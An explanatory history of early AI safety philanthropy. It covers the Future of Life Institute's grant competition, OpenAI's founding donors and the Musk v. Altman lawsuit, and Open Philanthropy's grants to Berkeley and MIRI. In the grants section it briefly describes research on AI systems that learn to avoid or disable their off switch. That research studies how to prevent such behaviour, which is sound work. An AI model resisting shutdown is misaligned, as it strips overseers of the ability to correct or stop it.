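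Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. About 300 applied, asking for roughly $100 million in total. Expert reviewers picked the strongest quarter, who then had until 17 May to write full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel ranked them by expected benefit per dollar. The institute announced 37 winners on 1 July, about one in eight applicants. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the money in an account and paid the universities on the institute's advice.

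Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely because it was considering adding money. Howie Lempel, one of its programme officers, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

Part of the problem was a condition on Musk's gift that allowed the institute to spend only $2 million in each of the three years. If the panel had committed the first $2 million and a quarter of it had gone to one-year projects, those projects would have needed nothing in the second and third years, and $1 million of the $6 million would have gone unspent. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Lempel also persuaded many of the applicants he approached to spread their budgets over more years.

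Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's choices but sometimes found the institute awkward to work with. The institute was both a partner in judging the proposals and a charity asking for money, so it had a reason to make the proposals sound good. Its early estimate of their quality led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong applications than it found.

The institute's annual reports give the total awarded as $7.1 million, while a later page on its website gives $6.5 million. The 37 award amounts the institute published in 2015 add up to about $6.7 million.

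### What the grants paid for

Russell received $342,727, the largest award for a single research project. His group studied a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only purpose is to satisfy the person, but it doesn't know what the person wants, so it has to learn by watching. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, without wanting any itself.

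The group then applied this idea to the off switch. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing her 10. If it goes ahead, she gains 2 points on average. If it first tells her the plan and lets her switch it off when the plan is bad, the average rises to 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch, unlike Steve Omohundro's chess robot, which has no uncertainty about its goal.

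The robot has less reason to ask first as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 points and asking first is worth 9.9. If the owner mistakenly stopped one good plan in 50, asking would be the worse choice. Russell's group had found a promising way to think about the shutdown problem, but it works best when the robot is unsure and the person is reliable.

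Russell also taught a graduate course on the subject to about 20 doctoral students. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave him more than $5.5 million for a new research centre at Berkeley (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*), 16 times his original award.

MIRI's main award was $250,000, for a project led by Benja Fallenstein. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the project with a method called logical induction, which assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. An AI that rewrites itself might need something similar, because it can't work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do. MIRI was already focused on this kind of question and would probably have pursued it without the grant.

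By far the largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for an AI policy centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published one of the best-known papers to come out of it. If an operator often stops a robot while it is learning, the robot may learn to avoid being stopped. Armstrong and Orseau showed how some learning systems could ignore the interruptions when learning, and so have no reason to resist them.

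The awards in law and economics were smaller. Two of them funded work on problems other than loss of control. Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm that its makers couldn't predict. He presented a paper on it at Stanford in March 2016 and planned a book. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs, which he was still organising at the end of 2016.

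### The effect on academic research

By the institute's count, its grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops by the end of 2016. These figures are a better measure of how active the researchers were than of how much safety research they did, because some of the papers had little to do with safety. One of Russell's papers described a more efficient way for AI systems to plan further ahead, which sounds like the capabilities work that the call for proposals had excluded.

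In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it had become more concerned that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research without changing it. Its staff thought four of the funded projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the competition. Eight more were by people in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway. The staff had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

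About eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's money, although the panel might have funded some of them by cutting other grants. Six of the eight had gone fairly well after a year. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the time he had spent.

The competition may have lost some of its best applicants because its budgets were low. On the advice of expert reviewers, the institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the grants were too small to justify the paperwork. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did not return for the second round. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the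 method behind today's most capable AI systems.

The open letter may have influenced other funders as much as the grants did. Partly because of the letter, an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, contacted Russell. Russell then pressed for language similar to the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a connection with a US military research programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but had no direct evidence.

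Musk's gift came between the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI, which also hired safety researchers, so nobody can say how much the field would have grown without the gift. The grant competition it funded gave academics a respectable way to get paid for studying AI safety, when almost none had existed before.

### Asilomar

The institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, a hotel on the California coast where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. About 160 people came, twice as many as in Puerto Rico. Musk and Tallinn appeared on a panel about superintelligence with Hassabis, Bostrom and Russell. DeepMind's founders talked at the conference with Reid Hoffman, who backed their plan to become independent of Google.

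The participants agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of them. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that AI systems that can improve themselves should be subject to strict controls. These went further than the 2015 letter, and leaders of competing companies signed them. But the principles had no deadlines or penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies followed them.

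### Buterin's gift and the campaigns against the labs

In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark said he wanted to speed up safety research but was not at that time advocating slower research on making AI more powerful.

The institute was still small in 2020, when it took in $482,479. In 2021 it took in $549.5 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. Nearly all of the increase presumably came from a cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, which Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, puts at $665.8 million. The two figures may differ because they value the gift at different times, as cryptocurrency prices were changing quickly. Even the lower figure is about 55 times what Musk promised.

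Buterin attached no conditions and has no role in the institute's decisions. The institute kept part of the money as an endowment, so it no longer has to please other donors or the AI companies. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. It raised less than that and drew on its reserves for the rest.

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it, including Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. No major lab paused in response. In the autumn of 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had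 signed the 2015 letter, also signed this statement, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

The Future of Life Institute now refuses donations from any company trying to build AGI, and its *Finances* page names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, is still one of the institute's five directors.

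## The founding donors of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since AI was coming anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn as much as employees of a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

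Musk later sued Altman, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them on LessWrong, along with others that OpenAI released in its own defence. Lawyers blacked out many of the names and both sides chose what to publish, but few donors leave such a detailed record of their thinking.

Altman's reasoning resembles Peter Thiel's 2007 warning about leaving dangerous technologies to evil people, but it applied to any competitor Altman trusted less than himself. Altman also didn't address how Google would respond to a rival. Even if nobody can stop AI, a new laboratory may change how soon it arrives and how carefully people build it.

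Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator's startups, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Altman also had a letter calling for AI regulation, which he wanted to hold back until the project was under way.

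"Agree on all," Musk replied. He wrote this before he hosted DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX that August.

### What Musk was afraid of

Musk has often traced OpenAI to a quarrel with his friend Larry Page of Google. In a 2023 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he said that when he raised the dangers of AI, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk concluded that Page couldn't be trusted with AGI, and the friendship ended. A reader commenting on the email archive suggested that Page may have meant only that a machine with everything people value about themselves would be a worthy successor. Musk is the main source for the conversation, so it's hard to know what Page meant.

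In his emails at the time, Musk worried more about Demis Hassabis. He told colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of creating AGI within two or three years was probably above 10 percent, which turned out to be much too high.

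Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a badly designed superintelligence to be a disaster whoever owned it, while Musk was at least as worried about an AI that obeyed its owner. In April 2016, after Mark Zuckerberg had called such fears hysterical, Musk wrote to his chief of staff that people should approach AI cautiously and make sure no one company or person controlled it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." Spreading AI widely is a sensible way to guard against a would-be dictator, but it does little to prevent harm from an AI that nobody can control.

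### The other backers

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Its named donors were Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston, YC Research, Amazon Web Services and the Indian technology company Infosys. Brockman, formerly the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, would also help run the laboratory. Its research director was Ilya Sutskever. He had been one of three people in a company that Google outbid DeepMind to buy in 2012.

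Many of the donors came from Altman's circle. Livingston had co-founded Y Combinator, and YC Research was its nonprofit arm. Thiel was a part-time partner at Y Combinator, and Altman had told Musk in June that he was by then "very involved". Thiel had recently stopped giving to MIRI. His donation to OpenAI, which promised to build AGI, fits what he had wanted since 2007, though this is an inference from his other statements. Amazon sells the cloud computing that an AI laboratory needs, and both corporate donors could expect some benefit from being close to the research.

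Hoffman's actions are better evidence of his aims than the emails are. He donated in 2015, paid salaries and running costs when Musk stopped giving in 2017, and helped lead OpenAI's first investment round in 2019. In between, he offered $1 billion to make DeepMind independent of Google. The simplest explanation is that he wanted several strong laboratories with public missions, and cared less than Musk about which of them won. He also joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after it bought LinkedIn, and Microsoft began investing in OpenAI two years later.

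Jaan Tallinn was not one of the backers, although Fortune described him as one. Semafor reported that he contributed no money, and the 2015 announcement doesn't list him as a donor. His name doesn't appear in the emails either, but this is weak evidence because so many names are blacked out.

### A billion dollars, announced and received

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015 Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

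OpenAI (2024) reports that by March 2024 the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, is a little over an eighth of the announced sum. It includes $30 million from Open Philanthropy, which was not among the original backers.

Musk had guaranteed in a private email to cover the rest of the $1 billion, which would have cost him about $900 million. He gave around 5 percent of that. But OpenAI had said in its announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years, and nobody had set a date for the remainder. Musk left after a little over two years. The $1 billion figure mainly helped with recruiting, which required only that people find it believable.

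Three figures are commonly given for Musk's total contributions to OpenAI. OpenAI says the nonprofit received at most $45 million from him. This is consistent with Musk's 2024 complaint, which says he contributed more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020. The third figure, $38 million, comes from the lawsuit that went to trial. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes it as seed funding given through an intermediary. Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017, so the extra $6 million or so may be other support he provided over the next three years, but this is a guess because none of these accounts breaks down the totals.

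OpenAI spent much of its cash competing for researchers. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The founding researchers had accepted salaries of $175,000, which OpenAI raised by $100,000 the day after the announcement. Even then it paid far less than its competitors. In February 2016 Brockman was trying to hire a researcher who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in shares. Musk told him to offer more, because OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

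Microsoft offered support worth more than Musk's. In September 2016 it proposed selling OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million if OpenAI promoted Microsoft's cloud service to other researchers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could leave at any time, and Musk accepted. He was protecting OpenAI's independence, which he could do with a short email in 2016 because OpenAI still needed fairly little support.

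### The safeguards, and whether openness was one

In return for their money, OpenAI's donors could hope only for some assurance about how it would use what it built.

OpenAI's legal form was part of that assurance. A nonprofit has no owners who can demand a profit, and the announcement described OpenAI as free from any obligation to generate financial returns. Musk helped edit that passage by email, but three weeks earlier he had written to Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. Both emails became very important a decade later.

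Altman also promised that the board would control dangerous releases. Under his plan of 20 November, the directors would be Musk, Sutskever and himself, and they would later elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. This was a stronger safeguard than DeepMind's Ethics Board in one respect, because it didn't depend on anyone declaring that AGI had arrived. But someone still had to notice that a system was dangerous, and two of the three proposed directors, Altman and Sutskever, were building the laboratory.

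The best-known safeguard was openness. If OpenAI gave its work away, no single company could keep AGI for itself. Brockman told a Wired fact-checker in March 2016 that if many people had AI of about the same ability, they could hold any bad actor in check. This works only if defending against a powerful AI is about as easy as attacking with one. If a single user can do irreparable harm before anyone reacts, giving more people access increases the danger.

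On 2 January 2016, within a month of the launch, a correspondent whose name lawyers later removed wrote to Musk with a similar objection. The correspondent argued that publishing everything would not solve the safety problem and might be "very dangerous", and pointed him to *Should AI be open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders.

Sutskever replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast intelligence explosion. If one occurs, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that has published all its methods makes it easy for any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to skip the safety work and build AI first. Sutskever didn't dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once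 it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

Musk answered five minutes later: "Yup".

OpenAI did not completely hide that its research might not stay open. Brockman told Wired that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved the wording. In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Musk had read the draft and written "Sounds fine". Donors who thought they were funding permanently open research misunderstood the founders' intentions, though the laboratory's name encouraged the mistake.

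### The fight for control in 2017

In mid-2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's biggest problem was computing power. Until recently, researchers couldn't use hundreds of chips on one experiment, so Google's huge supply had only let it run more experiments at once, but now it could run much bigger ones. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used in AI training, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought people might build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, and that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment.

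The larger cluster would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million a year to run. If OpenAI's 55 employees each earned $300,000, the usual offer for a new researcher including bonus, they would have cost about $16.5 million a year. The total would be around $34 million for one year, and all the donations OpenAI ever reported would have covered about four years at that rate. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, which would have used up the money much sooner.

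Musk agreed that the structure had to change. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

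Musk wanted to be chief executive of the proposed for-profit and to own more than half of it. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for him and OpenAI, understood that he would accept only a 50 to 60 percent stake. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI's second post about the dispute (2024), reports that Musk said on one call that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

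Musk set out his plan for the board in an email on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four directors would have a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he was comfortable with.

Under Musk's rules, a new director could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, which takes six votes on a board of seven. Musk's four directors could therefore refuse every newcomer and keep their majority for as long as they liked, so his promise to give up control would have depended entirely on his goodwill. He may not have intended this, since he wrote that he was very tired and didn't want to overcomplicate things.

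Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts", in which they said that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

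Musk had argued that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman could always leave. They answered that once a company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than anyone who left. DeepMind's founders learned something similar when they threatened to leave Google.

The two men did not fully trust Altman either. They asked why being chief executive was so important to him, since his reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that they had not objected sooner because they hoped to make money within two or three years.

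Musk replied within ten minutes. He told them to either start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

The donors now had to decide whether a nonprofit could raise enough money. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could get hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. According to Zilis, Altman also said that "Holden", evidently Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, disliked the for-profit plan and might give much more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

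### Musk's exit and the capped-profit company

In January 2018 OpenAI considered selling its own cryptocurrency to the public. Some of its safety researchers objected, and Musk refused to support the idea because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. He wrote on 31 January that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that the rich people he had talked to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

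Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who by then ran AI at Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. He warned that continuing to publish its research might make things worse, because Google could copy each advance and apply it at a much larger scale. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales would pay for the research. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman and called it exactly right, though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of counterbalancing Google.

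OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018 and told the team at a farewell meeting that they should try to raise billions of dollars a year. That December he said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." He was right about how much money OpenAI would need, but he badly underestimated its ability to raise it.

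In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new kind of company whose investors could make a profit, but only up to a limit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

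Hoffman and Khosla Ventures led the round. Hoffman was also on the nonprofit's board, so the voting rule applied to him. By investing, he gained a chance of financial return, which the other founding donors did not get from their gifts.

OpenAI says it offered Musk shares several times and that he turned them down. Altman sent him the announcement before it came out, and Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company. But in October 2022, after reading that OpenAI was worth $20 billion, he texted Altman that he had provided most of the early funding, adding, "This is a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it felt bad, offered him shares again, and said he had seen no other way to raise the money. Musk founded xAI the following year.

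### Musk v. Altman

On 5 August 2024, Musk filed the case that later went to trial. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which arises when someone hands over property on the understanding that the recipient will use it for a particular charitable purpose. He claimed that Altman and Brockman broke that trust by turning OpenAI into a business and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft helped them. At one stage he was also suing Hoffman, another founding donor, who is listed as a defendant in a March 2025 order from the US District Court, Northern District of California (2025).

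In that order Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In February 2025 Musk also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI rejected the offer and completed its restructuring later that year. In January 2026 the judge declined to dismiss the case and sent it to a jury, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported.

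The trial began in Oakland in late April. Musk testified that he had lent OpenAI his time, money and reputation, and had left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and refused him a fair share. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped paying when they said no, and sued only after he had a competing company. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) gives both accounts. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about a journal from OpenAI's early days in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

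OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The published emails partly support them. Altman often told Musk that OpenAI would be a nonprofit working for the good of the world, but Musk did not make his gifts conditional on this when he began giving. He came closest to setting a condition in an angry email in September 2017, and his direct donations ended that year. He had also proposed a for-profit structure himself, and had a company registered for the purpose five days before that email. However, a gift can create a trust without using the word "condition". OpenAI had asked the public for support as a charity, and its founders knew that people gave for that reason.

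Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. The nonprofit still owns about a quarter of the business. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so the stake would be worth around $200 billion, more than a thousand times what all the donors gave. The charity has done very well financially, but the donors had also wanted a board with the power to put safety ahead of profit, and the nonprofit's board no longer has sole control over the company.

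The jury did not reach that question. Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the harm before August 2021, and the cutoff for the second was August 2022. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits.

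His own messages made this difficult to believe. He had read the 2019 announcement before it was published, and he had complained of a bait and switch months before the 2023 investment. That complaint came after both deadlines, so it would have fitted a claim that he found out in the autumn of 2022, but it doesn't fit the date he gave. His better argument was that the company he read about in 2019 still had a cap on profits and a nonprofit in charge, so it departed less from the original plan than what came later.

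On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The clerk announced the verdict while an economist was explaining to the judge how $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations. That sum was about 3,500 times the $38 million Musk had donated. An investor who put the same amount into OpenAI's first round in 2019 could have received at most $3.8 billion under the original cap. Musk had asked for the damages to go to charity (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

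The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. She said there was substantial evidence for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot". Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. The ruling therefore shows other donors the risk of waiting too long to sue, but it doesn't settle whether a founder's emails can bind a charity to its original purpose.

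Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not appeal immediately because other parts of the case were unfinished, so on 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary covering events up to 10 August, reported that she had not yet entered one and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were continuing, as were OpenAI's counterclaims, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything together.

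Some headlines from that summer about a Musk appeal already under way refer to a different lawsuit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI employees. In July, Blumberg reported in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that xAI had given notice of an appeal after a San Francisco judge dismissed that case for the second time.

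## Open Philanthropy and its grant to OpenAI

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid professional staff to compare causes and investigate grants. This work began in 2011 as a small project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell and later took the name Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had spent years doubting that the Singularity Institute deserved donations. In 2016 Open Philanthropy began funding the institute, by then renamed MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

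### Giving through a staff

Elon Musk announced his $10 million for AI safety ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. Open Philanthropy sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to the same conference but didn't make AI a major priority until 16 months later. In between, its staff compared AI with engineered diseases, geomagnetic storms and other possible disasters, helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grant competition, and hired a specialist. They also left a written record of their doubts.

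Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few people, including himself, major weight in choosing causes and grants, and he compared it to a hedge fund or venture capital firm. A sceptic in his position could stop Open Philanthropy from funding a whole cause. Jaan Tallinn's process, by contrast, gives each adviser a separate budget, so one sceptic can't stop the others from funding something.

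Open Philanthropy said that its explanation of its first grant to MIRI mainly reported the judgements of Karnofsky and two programme officers, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey. It didn't mention Moskovitz or Tuna. The couple had delegated much of the thinking, but the explanation doesn't show how closely they checked the results.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky described his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published in September 2016. He had accepted since 2007 that a powerful AI would not necessarily share human values, but he held back because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments. He assumed that such an important subject must have experts, and that they had strong objections they weren't bothering to write down. His best guess at the objection was the distinction he had drawn in 2012 between tools,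 which give advice, and agents, which act.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013. He gathered from friends in machine learning that their colleagues mostly had no concrete reason for dismissing the danger. They weren't interested in it, or were afraid of looking unserious.

The reception of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then served as a rough test of Karnofsky's views. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, so he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher using his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference persuaded him that there were no strong hidden objections,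 although he thought the open letter that followed was too broad to count as endorsing Bostrom.

Reinforcement learning and deep learning also made Karnofsky less confident that the tool approach would work, though he still thought it might. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives, so it may be easier to build a good agent this way than a good tool. Karnofsky had also imagined tools that could show people how they reached their answers, but deep learning produces systems whose inner workings are hard to understand.

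Most of Karnofsky's evidence concerned what experts believed or had never thought about. It removed his main reason for dismissing the argument, but it also suggested that few experts had tested the case for worrying about the danger. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff, so he relied on people who were already convinced. He also shared a house with Beckstead, who had come from Bostrom's institute, though he considered his changing social circle a minor influence.

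In early 2015 Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity above AI, partly because Musk's $10 million might already have paid for the most useful work on AI. The grant competition showed that plenty of good work still needed money. By September GiveWell (2015) had raised AI's priority and was considering a full-time hire. According to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, the job went to Dewey, who had been working on AI for a trial period.

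Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell in May 2016, when Karnofsky published his case for making AI a major priority. His case concerned "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that it would arrive within 20 years, and thought the stakes more than made up for the low probability.

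The 10 percent was far higher than the one-in-a-trillion chances in the reasoning he had rejected, but it was only the chance that the technology would arrive. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, and the chance that a particular grant would prevent one was smaller still. His argument also depended on whether useful work could be done many years in advance, which he had doubted for longer than he had doubted the importance of the problem. He was now willing to bet that it could, mainly because the work would also train people who could respond to later developments.

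He listed the ways he might be wrong. His closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber", and publicity might frighten governments into regulating AI too early, which he thought would do more harm than good. To find critics, his staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined. Most of those who talked had spent little time on the subject, so their general support was weak evidence.

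### Berkeley and MIRI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and could eventually spend about $7 million a year. The grant averaged only about $1.1 million a year, but Russell had little other money, and Open Philanthropy (2016) knew of nobody else who would consider giving a substantial amount soon.

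The staff made the grant partly to make AI safety research more respectable. They thought a well-funded centre at a leading university would make it easier for students to learn about the field and for researchers to build careers in it. They also recorded a forecast so that they could check their judgement later. They gave a 50 percent chance that, within two years, the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the view of at least one of their technical advisers. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant that it now lists as $11,955,246 over five years.

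MIRI was harder to judge. It chose five recent results to be reviewed, and Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to assess most of them. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. Most reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

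MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. If that is true, the research is very hard for any outsider to evaluate. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was generally the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The staff could take this as a sign that he understood something the others had missed, or as an example of how people tend to value a subject they have spent years on.

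Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year. It decided that it could defend any figure from nothing to the full amount, and gave $500,000. It gave the money partly to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the problem, and partly to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the review. Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety. It also said it chose the sum to signal its attitude accurately, since other donors would treat the size of the grant as a verdict on MIRI.

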